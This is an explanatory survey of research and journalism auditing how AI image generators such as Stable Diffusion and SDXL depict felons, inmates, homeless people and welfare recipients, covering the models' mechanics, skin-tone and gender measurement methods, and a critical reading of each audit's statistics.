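# How AI image generators depict convicts, felons, homeless people and welfare recipients

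## What happens when a prompt names a condition but not a face

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. "A felon" is an unspecified prompt because it names a role or condition but leaves out race, skin tone, gender and age. Researchers study such prompts through audits, in which they run the same prompt through a model many times and count who appears in the pictures.

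The words "a felon" mean only that a court has convicted someone of a serious crime. A photograph-like image of a felon must also show details the words leave open, such as skin colour, apparent age and gender, hair, expression, clothes, background and lighting. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, treat this as a main reason why bias in images is hard to remove, because the model has to fill in whatever the prompt omits and does so according to norms in its training data. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that prompts leave such details open and says it aims to show a relevant range of people instead of defaulting to the most common demographics.

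### From words to a picture

Most direct evidence on how image generators depict felons, prisoners and homeless people comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. Their design follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

Training starts from pictures with captions. For Stable Diffusion v1.5 these came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs from the internet. One network compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, which keeps what the eye would notice. The training software then adds random noise to the latent, and a second network has to estimate the noise, given the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption. The measure of its error is

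loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, and τ(y) is the caption y after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts the network until the error is small.

The word "felon" enters the model through the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP or its open counterpart OpenCLIP, networks that learned from captioned pictures to represent matching images and texts with similar numbers. SDXL, the 2023 version that several audits examine, uses both. A mechanism called cross-attention feeds the encoded words into the denoising network, so the prompt can influence every part of the picture at every step.

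To make a new picture, the model runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network estimates what part of it is noise, the software removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026), an audit of 40 social roles in SDXL, used 50 of these steps per picture. After the last step, a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

According to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the output of a well-trained diffusion model follows the distribution of its training data. Generating an image involves no check against court records or a census. For "a felon", the relevant data are pictures that people captioned with that word or similar ones. Those pictures are a sample of what people photograph, draw and publish about felons, which may look quite unlike felons as a population.

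Most generators also push the result further towards the prompt, by a technique known as classifier-free guidance. At each step the software makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

When w is zero, the prompt has its ordinary weight. As w rises, the picture moves towards the features that distinguish "felon" pictures from pictures in general. Podell and colleagues note that guidance improves quality but reduces diversity. If darker skin is one of those distinguishing features in the training data, guidance could strengthen it along with the orange jumpsuit. This is an inference from the formula, which Podell and colleagues did not test on skin tone. They do warn, in their list of SDXL's limitations, that large training datasets can introduce social and racial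 biases and that the model may make them worse.

### Why auditors count many pictures

Each run normally starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. A single picture of a dark-skinned felon is weak evidence of anything, since dark and light skin are both common among real felons. With a hundred pictures from the same prompt, an auditor can measure what share look male or what the average skin tone is.

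Generating more pictures per prompt gives a more precise estimate of that distribution. Bianchi and colleagues made 100 per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1-4, and OpenAI resampled each of its prompts 20 times. If a model's true share of women for some prompt is one half, the usual formula for sampling error implies that 19 out of 20 samples of 100 pictures will show between roughly 40 and 60 percent women. With 20 pictures, the range widens to about 28 to 72 percent. Twenty pictures are enough to detect that a model almost always draws the same kind of person but too few to measure a moderate imbalance for a single prompt, although pooling many prompts helps.

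Prompt wording is a separate source of variation. Bianchi and colleagues tried several templates and got similar results from all of them. They chose "a photo of the face of" because it gave clearer faces.

Some newer generators don't use diffusion. OpenAI describes the image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that the model builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Counting works just as well for these generators, because an auditor needs only the finished pictures. It is less clear what the count measures, though, because a commercial product adds other software to the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes text classifiers that can block a request before generation begins and a final check on the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the September 2026 successor as built on the same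 foundations. An audit of such a product measures the model and the added software together, including refusals, whereas an audit of SDXL on a researcher's own computer comes closer to measuring the model alone.

### Convicts, felons, inmates and the poor are different groups

The labels in these audits are easy to confuse. A felon is someone convicted of a felony, the more serious class of crime in US law, and the label tends to remain in use for decades after release. An inmate is in jail or prison now, and may be awaiting trial with no conviction. "Prisoner" mostly overlaps with "inmate", while "convict" is an older word for someone who has been found guilty or is serving a sentence. Someone on parole has left prison before the end of a sentence and lives under supervision. Homelessness is a housing situation, sometimes a brief one. A welfare recipient draws public benefits, though people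 disagree about which benefits count.

The audits define these groups differently. Ding and colleagues used separate prompts for "a convict", "a felon", "an inmate", "a prisoner", "a homeless person" and "a welfare recipient", but for some analyses they pooled the first four with "a drug dealer" and "a gang member". *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) included having a criminal record, being on parole after prison, and being homeless. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing". "Thug" is an insult with no legal meaning, so a result for it does not carry over to people on parole. The distinctions also matter when comparing the pictures with official figures, because the people in prison today are a different population from everyone who has ever had a felony conviction.

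None of these conditions has an inherent look. A person's criminal record and income aren't visible. A uniform can mark an inmate, but felons outside prison don't wear one. A sleeping bag on a pavement can suggest homelessness. Neither the uniform nor the sleeping bag indicates the person's skin colour.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude from this that the idea of generating "the face of a poor person" is itself problematic, whatever face the model produces. They argue that class and race are not fixed physical properties, and that a model can't depict a trait that is unrelated to appearance, or ought to be, without making dangerous assumptions.

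The correlation between poverty and race in many countries is a weak defense of such pictures, because a correlation across millions of people can't show from one face whether a person is poor, and a prompt for a single face asks for exactly that. A better defense is that newspapers and charities illustrated poverty with particular faces long before image generators existed, and a request for such a picture will get either some face or a refusal. On that view, what matters is which faces come up and how often. Even if Bianchi and colleagues are right that no mix of faces makes the request harmless, some mixes can still be worse than others. OpenAI declines to name a target and says its measurements do not imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race.

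### Stereotype, amplification and harm

A stereotype is a widely shared, oversimplified belief that ties a group to a trait, such as that poor people are dark-skinned. Bianchi and colleagues define stereotype amplification as the distortion and exaggeration of real correlations between social identities and social roles, sometimes until the link seems universal. In an audit, this means that a group is over- or under-represented in the pictures relative to its share of the real population. The researchers could calculate this for occupations because US labour statistics supply the real shares. For example, 56 percent of software developers identified as white, while an automated method labelled 99 percent of the generated ones white. The same calculation is impossible for "a thug" because there are no population statistics on thugs.

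Whether a model appears to exaggerate depends on the baseline. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 36 papers, reports that some researchers compare a model's output with its training pictures instead of the population. A model could reproduce its training pictures faithfully and still exaggerate how common a trait is in the population, if those pictures already exaggerated it.

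Representational harm is a wrong done by the way a group is portrayed. Following earlier work, Wilson and colleagues apply the term to depictions that erase a group or show it in an unfavourable or demeaning light. It is usually contrasted with allocational harm, which is the loss of something concrete such as a job, a loan or a service. The two can be connected. For example, Wan and colleagues suggest that people could be falsely convicted if police used a biased generator to sketch suspects.

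Wilson and colleagues point out that a picture of a poor person can do representational harm in two ways at once, by reinforcing beliefs about how much money dark-skinned people have and beliefs about what poor people look like. Being poor is a stigmatized identity, a trait that society devalues, as is having a criminal record. Representational harm does not require amplification, since a set of inmate images that matched prison statistics exactly could still be demeaning if every face snarled.

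### Measuring skin tone and gender

Auditors use scales such as Fitzpatrick and Monk to classify skin tones. The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, sorts skin into six types by how readily it burns or tans; audits usually count types IV to VI as darker. The Monk scale runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Human raters can assign either by eye, but Wilson and colleagues note that fixed scales often have reliability problems or represent darker skin poorly.

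Software can also assign a Monk value. Ding and colleagues masked out everything but facial skin, then took the median colour of the remaining pixels and matched it to the nearest of the ten Monk reference colours. A slight change in exposure can therefore move a face a whole step if its colour lies midway between two references.

Wilson and colleagues avoided steps altogether and used two continuous measures. Perceptual lightness, written L*, runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and they count skin at 60 or below as dark. Hue angle, h*, captures how red or yellow a colour is:

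h* = arctan(b* / a*)

The value a* places a colour between green and red, and b* places it between blue and yellow. For skin colours, a low hue angle means redder and a high one means yellower, with the dividing line at 55 degrees. A face with a* of 15 and b* of 20 has a hue angle of about 53 degrees, just on the reddish side. Hue matters because, in research that Wilson and colleagues cite, people with yellower skin were more likely to experience discrimination. To compare two skin tones, they also use ΔE, which estimates how different two colours look to a person. When ΔE is below about 5, viewers struggle to tell two facial skin tones apart.

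All these methods measure pixel colour, which depends on lighting. A man in a dim cell has a lower L* than the same man beside a window. Wilson and colleagues dealt with this by adding "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt. Ding and colleagues kept their prompts bare, which is closer to what an ordinary user might type, but if SDXL tends to place prisoners in gloomy rooms, some of the darkness they measured could come from the lighting. Skin detection can also go wrong. Wilson and colleagues located skin with a network trained on photographs of celebrities, and they discarded any image in which skin filled less than a tenth of the frame. This might exclude homeless people with hoods and heavy beards more often than bare-faced ones.

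A generated face has no gender identity, so "gender" in this research means gender perceived from appearance, as Wan and colleagues stress. Some studies ask human raters to judge it, and many use automated classifiers. Only 6 of the 36 papers in the survey looked beyond two genders. Wan and colleagues report objections that appearance should not determine gender and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. Classifiers can also mislabel faces. If one labelled a fifth of the women as men but no men as women, it would count 24 women in a set of 100 pictures that showed 30. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their face and gender tools may have such biases.

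Race is even harder to measure, because skin tones vary widely within every racial group and no tone belongs to only one group. Race is a social classification, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that the US census categories have changed over time, often for political reasons. They nonetheless labelled generated faces by race, using CLIP to compare each face with averages of photographs of people who had stated their own race. CLIP is the same kind of network that encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, so the labels show how CLIP groups the faces and may not match what a human viewer would see. Wilson and colleagues measured only skin tone and declined to infer race from it. That avoids these labelling problems but makes the images harder to compare with official figures, because US prison and poverty statistics record race and ethnicity, not L*, and there is no exact way to convert between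 them.

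## The first audits by researchers and reporters, 2022 to 2023

The earliest audits measured much less than this. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and people who wanted to know what it produced for a given word mostly typed the word in and looked. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made this easier with the Stable Diffusion Explorer, an online tool that let visitors pair an occupation with an adjective. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes* that the model depicted an "assertive firefighter" as a white man and a "committed janitor" as a person of colour. The article appeared in the same week of November 2022 as the preprint by Bianchi and colleagues, who prompted the model directly about poverty and crime.

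### Ten descriptors in Stable Diffusion v1-4

Bianchi and colleagues picked ten common descriptors, among them "a poor person", "a thug", "a person stealing", "a terrorist" and "an illegal person". They generated 100 faces for each and printed ten of them, chosen at random. The faces for "a poor person" and "a thug" had dark skin and features the team calls stereotypically Black, and "a person stealing" produced similar faces. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an illegal person" also produced brown faces. For "an attractive person", the model tended towards pale skin, blue eyes and long, straight hair.

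The team gave no numbers for these findings. It counted only its occupation pictures and described what it saw in the pictures for the ten descriptors. Dark skin was typical of the "poor" faces, for example, but a reader can't tell whether it appeared in 70 of the 100 or in all of them. Printing ten faces chosen at random does help. If 40 of the 100 had light skin, a random ten would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, so ten uniformly dark faces would be strong evidence that fewer than 40 had light skin.

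Bianchi and colleagues did not choose their descriptors at random, and they acknowledge that they foregrounded striking cases. They explain that nobody yet understood these models well enough to know what to count, and that websites offering image generators advertised them with pictures picked for their beauty. They also cite research suggesting that vivid examples move people to act more than rates do. This is a reasonable way to write a warning. A few clear cases are enough to show that an ordinary prompt can produce a racial stereotype, but they can't show how many ordinary prompts do so. The result for "a poor person" is more informative than those for "thug" and "terrorist", which were likely to produce stereotypes because both words already carried racial associations in American media.

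AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) later found a similar pattern in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They used SDXL to generate 10,000 images for each of eight attributes and sorted them with a classifier of perceived race. The classifier labelled most of the faces for "criminal" and for "poor" as Black. For "terrorist", the most common label was Middle Eastern, and the classifier labelled none of the images White. The same model's output for "a photo of a person" was 47 percent White and 33 percent Black, so adding a word about crime or poverty changed the racial mix substantially.

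With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point. Classifier error is harder to bound. For example, if the classifier had learned to associate beards with Middle Eastern origin, the "terrorist" result would partly reflect how often the images showed beards. AlDahoul and colleagues tested SDXL, not v1-4, so their results show that the pattern held in a later version but don't give the missing percentages for the earlier one.

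### Asking for the opposite

Bianchi and colleagues also tried prompts that named a nationality. When prompted for a man with his car, Stable Diffusion produced a car in bad condition for an Ethiopian or Iraqi man and a shiny new one for an American man, although no prompt mentioned the car's condition.

This is probably the paper's best-known example, and it rests on two printed pictures per nationality. The pictures are random draws, but the team chose which prompts to print. If each car were equally likely to be new or old, six pictures would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching this pattern exactly. That is unlikely for any one prompt, but a team that tries dozens and prints the most striking could well find it by luck. Luck is an unconvincing explanation here because the same link between Africa and poverty also appeared in pictures of houses and household objects.

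The team tried to correct this by asking for wealth in their prompts about houses. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the man now wore a suit, but the house stayed the same. Asking for "his fancy house" or "his mansion" still produced a simple hut or a broken structure. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion, however, returned a photograph of a man in opulent African clothing in front of an ornate house. Such photographs therefore existed online, though one search result doesn't show how many were in the training data.

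The counter-prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, now with blue eyes and a few other features associated with whiteness. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the lead authors, put it a little more strongly in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, describing the results as "almost all" dark-skinned. "A white terrorist" often had the same long beard as "a terrorist". The team also added "from diverse cultures" to some prompts. This widened the range of faces for software developers and flight attendants, but 100 new images of terrorists still showed Middle Eastern features. The team guesses that the model associates "diverse" with being different from a white American default. If so, the phrase would push images of terrorists further toward the stereotype.

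Bianchi and colleagues conclude from these trials that the model is fundamentally unable to separate poverty from Blackness, whatever the prompt. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023), a later brief for policymakers, repeats the point. A handful of wordings is too few to support a claim about every prompt, and part of the result may have a more mundane explanation. Podell and colleagues describe a fault in SDXL that they call concept bleeding, in which an attribute ends up on the wrong part of the picture. When they asked for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves, the model produced one with a red hat and blue gloves. They suspect the text encoders, which may fail to tie each adjective to its noun. If v1-4 had the same weakness, it might easily have applied "white" to the eyes instead of the skin.

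Bleeding could explain why the word "white" failed to change the skin, but not why the skin was dark to begin with. The model must already have linked "poor person" with dark skin. But since bleeding could have made the correction fail, the failure doesn't prove that the link is unbreakable. A fairer test would put "white" in front of many nouns, including some with no connection to race or money, and measure how often it changes the skin.

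### "Poor" in three generators

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) compared images from October 2022 made with Stable Diffusion v1.5, Midjourney v3 and DALL-E 2. The researchers took 32 adjectives, such as "poor", "wealthy", "dishonest" and "friendly", from a psychological model of stereotypes and generated 12 portraits per adjective with each generator. The three researchers then each labelled every picture by eye, giving darker skin a score of +1, an in-between tone 0 and lighter skin a negative score, and averaged their scores.

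All three generators tended to produce darker-skinned men for "poor", which was the only adjective that did so strongly in Midjourney. When the prompt was just "portrait of a person", all three leaned towards lighter skin, though DALL-E did so less than the others. OpenAI had by then added a step that diversifies people when a prompt leaves out race and gender, as its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* explains.

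Twelve pictures is a small sample. A generator that gives darker skin half the time would show it in roughly a fifth to four fifths of the pictures in 19 out of 20 such sets. Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary for this reason. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for "poor", since three generators from three companies agreed, although all three were trained on pictures scraped from the web and may share some associations.

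From survey research on North American stereotypes, Fraser and colleagues had predicted that adjectives suggesting coldness or ill will would produce darker skin. Stable Diffusion instead produced lighter skin, most clearly for "dishonest" and "threatening", and DALL-E did the same for "untrustworthy", "threatening" and "unpleasant". The darker skin for "a thug" therefore seems to come from an association with that word, and presumably with the pictures that people caption with it, rather than from a general link between bad character and dark skin. That is a further reason to test "a felon", "a convict" and "an inmate" separately.

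The study also gives a rare look at how far hand labels can be trusted. The team reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between raters for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.75 (Stable Diffusion) to 0.92 (DALL-E) for gender, but only from 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. If two raters would agree on half the pictures by chance, a kappa of 0.54 means they agreed on 77 percent. Many of the disagreements would be between neighbouring labels, and averaging the three raters' labels reduces their effect. Fraser and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to uneven lighting. All three raters were highly educated women in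 their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin, and a different panel might draw the line between "lighter" and "in-between" differently.

### Bloomberg's 5,100 faces

In June 2023 Bloomberg published a much larger count by two of its journalists, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, the reporters had noticed at the end of 2022 that more and more institutions were using generated images in advertising and entertainment, with very little outside testing. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 5,100 faces, 300 for each of 17 keywords. Fourteen keywords were occupations, seven well paid and seven badly paid, and the other three were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". The investigation came out a month before Podell and colleagues described SDXL, so the images almost certainly came from an earlier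 version of Stable Diffusion.

*Stable Biases*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the reporters' method. They averaged the colour of the skin pixels in each image and matched the result to a Fitzpatrick skin type, counting the upper three types as darker. They judged gender themselves, as "man", "woman" or "ambiguous".

More than 80 percent of the "inmate" images fell into the three darker skin types. Nicoletti, posting as @Leonardonclt, put the ratio at five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one, or about 83 percent, in *Stable Diffusion Exhibited Biases for Prompts Featuring Professions* (2023). The darker types made up more than half of the "drug dealer" images. Almost all the people in the "terrorist" images had dark facial hair, and they often wore religious head coverings.

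These findings vary in strength. The inmate figure, 83 percent of 300 images, has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the sample was large enough to support the result. The "more than half" reported for drug dealers is weaker, because an even split can easily produce 54 or 55 percent in a sample of 300. Unless the actual count was well above that, the drug dealers may have been close to evenly divided between lighter and darker skin. The "terrorist" finding leaves little room for error because it describes beards and clothing, which the reporters could see without measuring colour.

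The weak point in the inmate figure is the line between the third and fourth skin types, because a change in lighting can move a face across it. This would hardly matter if most of the "darker" inmates were far down the scale, but if they clustered just past the line, slightly brighter lighting could change the figure. Because the figure combines all the darker skin types, it doesn't show which is the case.

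The hand labels for gender are more reliable. Women made up 3 percent of the "judge" images, or about nine faces in 300, while 34 percent of US judges are women. Labeling errors could explain that gap only if the reporters had labeled more than 90 women as men, which is implausible given how well the raters in Fraser and colleagues' study agreed on gender.

Nicoletti and Bass were less consistent about what they compared the pictures with. *Stable Biases* recounts their warning that skin colour does not equate to race, so their colour measurements cannot validly be compared with demographic statistics. Yet @Leonardonclt made that kind of comparison, setting the five-to-one ratio beside the claim that less than half of US prison inmates are people of colour. Whether that prison figure was the right one is a separate question. In an interview for Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?*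 (2023), Bass added that the training images come from all over the world, so US figures are not a perfect basis for comparison.

The prize entry's summary contains a different error, the claim that men with dark skin are more likely to commit crimes "according to Stable Diffusion". The reporters had measured how many generated inmates had dark skin. Their 300 pictures of inmates can't show how likely a dark-skinned man is to be an inmate, just as pictures of judges who are mostly men don't show that most men are judges. Viewers may still infer from the pictures that dark-skinned men are more likely to be criminals, which is one reason to worry about such pictures, but the model's output alone can't establish that viewers do this.

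### "A person at social services"

In November 2023 The Washington Post published an investigation using SDXL. Of all the prompts in these early tests, the Post's "a portrait photo of a person at social services" came closest to describing a welfare recipient. Every person SDXL generated for that prompt was non-white.

*Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023), from the photography news site PetaPixel, ran the Post's prompts through two other generators, Midjourney and an older version of DALL-E. PetaPixel did not yet have access to DALL-E 3. For the social services prompt, Midjourney produced only white people, and DALL-E's results fell somewhere between Midjourney's and the Post's. PetaPixel commented that Midjourney may not have interpreted the prompt correctly.

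The prompt itself is ambiguous, since a person "at social services" could be a benefits applicant or the official behind the desk. White officials and non-white applicants would both fit an American stereotype, so Midjourney's white faces are not evidence that it was less biased than SDXL. Interpreting either model's results would require knowing which role the people in the pictures had.

PetaPixel gives no counts. DALL-E returned four pictures at a time when Fraser and colleagues used it. If each generator returned four here, one that was equally likely to draw white and non-white people would still produce an all-white or all-non-white set one time in eight. The site concluded that DALL-E "is clearly stereotyping the least". That may be right across the site's whole set of prompts, and OpenAI's diversifying step gives a reason to expect it, but the social services pictures add very little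 support. They do show that three generators can respond quite differently to the same words, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to image generators in general.

### Stability AI's replies

Bass told Marketplace that when Bloomberg asked Stability AI for comment, the company said all AI models have inherent biases that reflect their training data. According to @Leonardonclt, the company was also working on an initiative to develop open-source models trained on data specific to different countries and cultures.

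The first part of this reply concedes the bias and attributes it to the data. It does not address Bloomberg's main charge, that the model makes the bias worse, though the word "representative" suggests that the pictures are only as skewed as the data. A few weeks later, Podell and colleagues, who thank Stability AI's staff for their help, gave a warning about bias that went further than this reply.

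National datasets might not have changed the images of inmates. They could well help with front doors and wedding clothes, where one country's customs are used to represent everyone's. But the association between prison and dark skin is familiar in American media, and a model trained only on American pictures might reproduce it just as strongly.

In the spring of 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Stability AI and OpenAI claimed to have introduced fixes such as blocking prompts likely to generate offensive images. The article is excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *See how biased AI image models are for yourself*. This was a change of tone for Stability AI, which, according to Fraser and colleagues, had rejected filters in the name of user freedom and left responsible use to the user. Blocking suits prompts that are themselves offensive, but "an inmate" and "a poor person"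 are ordinary phrases with many legitimate uses, so a filter for offensive wording would be unlikely to block them.

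## Forty social roles compared in one model

In 2026, Ding and colleagues at Duke University gave SDXL 1.0 forty short prompts, from "an architect" to "a welfare recipient", and generated more than 1,000 pictures for each. The prompts covered felons, inmates, homeless people and welfare recipients, four groups that no early audit had compared in the same model with enough pictures of each to tell them apart. The Duke audit is the most direct evidence on how an image generator depicts these groups.

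The team also wanted to show bias to people with no statistical training, so they blended the pictures for each prompt into a single composite face. They call the method GLEaN, for Generative Likeness Evaluation at N-Scale. The paper bases its main claims on classifiers that the team ran on the 40 composites. A supplementary table that the team made for a survey covers the separate pictures behind each composite. The results for the composites and the separate pictures mostly agree, except for welfare recipients.

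### From a thousand pictures to one face

The team generated the pictures in ComfyUI, a free program in which users build an image pipeline by connecting blocks. The program read the prompts from a text file and made a batch for each with the same settings. The guidance scale was 8, which corresponds to w = 7 in the guidance formula because software usually counts the scale as 1 + w. The team replaced the estimate without a prompt with one for the words "watermark, text", which steers the model away from lettering. If guidance strengthens whatever sets "felon" pictures apart, a lower scale might have produced a milder skew, but the team tried only one setting.

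Blending works only if the faces line up, so the next step was to discard pictures that wouldn't fit. A program called MediaPipe marked 468 points on each face, from which the team took the tip of the nose and the centre of each eye. They dropped a picture if the program found no face in it, or if the face failed any of three checks:

- The nose must lie within 4 percent of the picture's width from the midpoint between the eyes.
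- The distance from the nose to the nearer eye must be at least 65 percent of the distance to the farther one.
- The horizontal distance between the eyes must be at least three times the vertical distance, which allows a tilt of about 18 degrees.

These rules affect the results because the figures for individual pictures cover only those that passed. If SDXL often drew homeless people looking down or away, many of those pictures are missing. Ding and colleagues also worry that the model may distort the faces of some groups more often, which would lead the filter to remove more pictures of those groups.

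The software then rotated each remaining picture until the eyes were level, scaled it until they were 120 pixels apart, and moved it so that the left eye landed on a fixed point of an 800-by-800 canvas. At every position on the canvas it collected the colour values from all the pictures and kept the median:

composite(x, y, c) = median of I₁(x, y, c), I₂(x, y, c), …, I_N(x, y, c)

Here I₁ to I_N are the aligned pictures, x and y give the position, and c is the colour channel (red, green or blue).

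Ding and colleagues preferred the median to the mean because it ignores outliers and gives a sharper face. Suppose that at some point on the cheek, 60 pictures have a brightness near 200 and 40 have a brightness near 80. The mean is 152, which matches none of the faces. The median is near 200, and the 40 darker pictures barely affect it. So a composite can look like a clear portrait of one kind of person even when two fifths of the pictures show another. The researchers acknowledge that very different sets of faces can produce similar composites.

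Francis Galton, the English scientist who later coined the word "eugenics", made the first composite portraits from prison photographs while looking for criminal types. The photographs showed people convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery. In *Composite Portraits* (1879), he explained that he hung them in a stack with the eyes aligned and exposed each in turn for a few seconds on the same photographic plate. The blended faces were better looking than the originals, and what he called the "villainous irregularities" had disappeared. He still described the result as a picture of the man "liable to fall into crime", although he had found no sign of that disposition in the blended face.

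Galton's composite photographs worked much like a mean, so features that varied between sitters came out blurred. He treated the width of the blur as a measure of how much the faces differed. The GLEaN portraits use a median, which removes much of this blur, so viewers lose a clue to how much the underlying faces vary.

### What SDXL drew for nine of the prompts

The figures for separate pictures avoid the blending problem. The table gives them for the six prompts about crime, homelessness and welfare and, for comparison, for three well-paid occupations.

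| Prompt | Men (%) | Mean Monk tone |
|---|---|---|
| A convict | 97.48 | 8.66 |
| A felon | 97.64 | 7.83 |
| An inmate | 96.05 | 7.95 |
| A prisoner | 94.79 | 7.99 |
| A homeless person | 95.83 | 8.22 |
| A welfare recipient | 43.89 | 6.73 |
| A doctor | 90.70 | 5.28 |
| A lawyer | 90.16 | 5.74 |
| A business executive | 71.54 | 5.55 |

The gender figures come from CLIP. According to the supplement by Ding and colleagues, the team compared each picture with four phrases for men, such as "a photo of a man", and four for women. They averaged the similarity scores for each gender and converted them into a probability:

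p(man) = exp(s_m / 0.02) / [exp(s_m / 0.02) + exp(s_w / 0.02)]

The averages are s_m for men and s_w for women. A picture with an s_m of 0.25 and an s_w of 0.24 gets a 62 percent probability of showing a man, and it is counted as a man in the same way as a picture at 99 percent. The table doesn't show how many pictures had probabilities near 50 percent.

Men make up about 95 to 98 percent of the pictures for the four words for convicted or imprisoned people, and 96 percent for "a homeless person". SDXL drew men about as often for some other roles, with 97 percent for bankers and farmers and 96 percent for politicians and pastors. The nearly all-male pictures of felons could therefore reflect the model's general tendency to draw men more than anything it learned about crime. The real share of women also differs between these groups, so the same percentage can be nearly right for one and far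 off for another.

Skin tone separates the groups much better. Bankers average 5.84 on the Monk scale and pastors 6.54, while the groups described by the four words for convicted or imprisoned people all average 7.8 or more. Homeless people, at 8.22, are shown with darker skin than felons, inmates and prisoners, although the prompt doesn't mention crime. Only deportees (8.74), convicts (8.66), gang members (8.43) and refugees (8.24) are shown with darker skin than homeless people.

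The gap of 0.83 steps between "a convict" and "a felon" is surprising because the two words describe largely the same people. If the tones within a prompt typically vary by one and a half steps, the sampling error on a mean of 1,000 pictures is about a tenth of a step. The gap is far larger than that, but the gap of 0.04 between inmates and prisoners could easily be chance. "Convict" is the older word and may be linked to old photographs and film stills with darker tones, though nobody has tested this.

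The Monk values are probably too dark. The lowest average is 5.13, shared by receptionists, pharmacists and social workers, so none of the 40 averages falls in the lightest four steps of the scale. It would be odd if SDXL gave none of these roles mostly light skin, since other audits often found a leaning towards light skin. Ordinary shadows on the faces are a likelier explanation, because the Monk reference colours include no shadows. The difference between two prompts is therefore more informative than either value alone, provided that the lighting, which the team left to the model, was similar.

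Some figures also differ considerably from those for earlier versions. Women make up 26 percent of the judges in SDXL's images, compared with the 3 percent that Bloomberg's reporters counted in 2023. Differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How much the role explains

Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into five groups: white-collar, blue-collar, marginalized, criminal and benevolent. They report that a prompt's group explains 59 percent of the variance in skin tone.

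It comes from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the items from lightest to darkest and measures how far the groups' average ranks differ. A standard formula turns the test's result, H, into an effect size:

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

Here k is the number of groups (5) and n is the number of items (40). The published Monk values of the composites give an H of about 24.5, so η² is 0.59, which matches the reported figure.

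So the 59 percent describes differences among 40 blended faces, and blending removed the variation between pictures from the same prompt. The group would almost certainly explain less of the variation among the tens of thousands of separate pictures, where one felon may be much lighter than the next. The researchers also chose the groups themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. The white-collar group contains nurses and receptionists as well as "an elite" and "a trust-funder".

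The pattern also holds without the composites. The separate pictures have average Monk skin tones of about 8.1 for the criminal group, 7.7 for the marginalized, 6.6 for the blue-collar, 6.5 for the benevolent and 5.9 for the white-collar. The gap of more than two steps between the criminal and white-collar groups would remain even if quite a few roles were moved to other groups.

### Welfare recipients are an exception

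Averages vary considerably within the marginalized group. Deportees, refugees, homeless people and immigrants all average between 7.7 and 8.7. Orphans average 6.79 and welfare recipients 6.73, close to the mean of 6.67 for all 40 prompts. SDXL's welfare recipients are lighter on average than its astronauts (7.07) and about the same as its philanthropists (6.72).

Ding and colleagues nonetheless give "welfare recipient" as their first example of a stigmatized identity that correlates with darker skin. The correlation holds for stigmatized identities as a group, but the "welfare recipient" prompt contributes little to it.

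Welfare recipients may be less close to average than they appear, because 12 of the 40 prompts belong to the criminal and marginalized groups, which pull the mean towards darker skin. The other 28 prompts average 6.14, about 0.6 of a step lighter than the welfare recipients. A better baseline would be "a person" without any role, but this was not among the 40 prompts. The data support the claim that SDXL draws welfare recipients with somewhat darker skin than doctors or executives, but not that they belong in the same category as convicts and homeless people.

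Very different distributions can also have the same mean. If half the welfare recipients were at step 5 and half at steps 8 and 9, the average would be about the same as if every face were near step 7. Readers can't distinguish these cases using the published table.

Other prompts about poverty gave a different result in the same model. AlDahoul and colleagues found that their classifier labelled most SDXL faces for "poor" as Black, and The Washington Post found only non-white people in images of people at "social services". The prompt "welfare recipient" seems to produce a more mixed set of faces, although the differences may come from the measurements.

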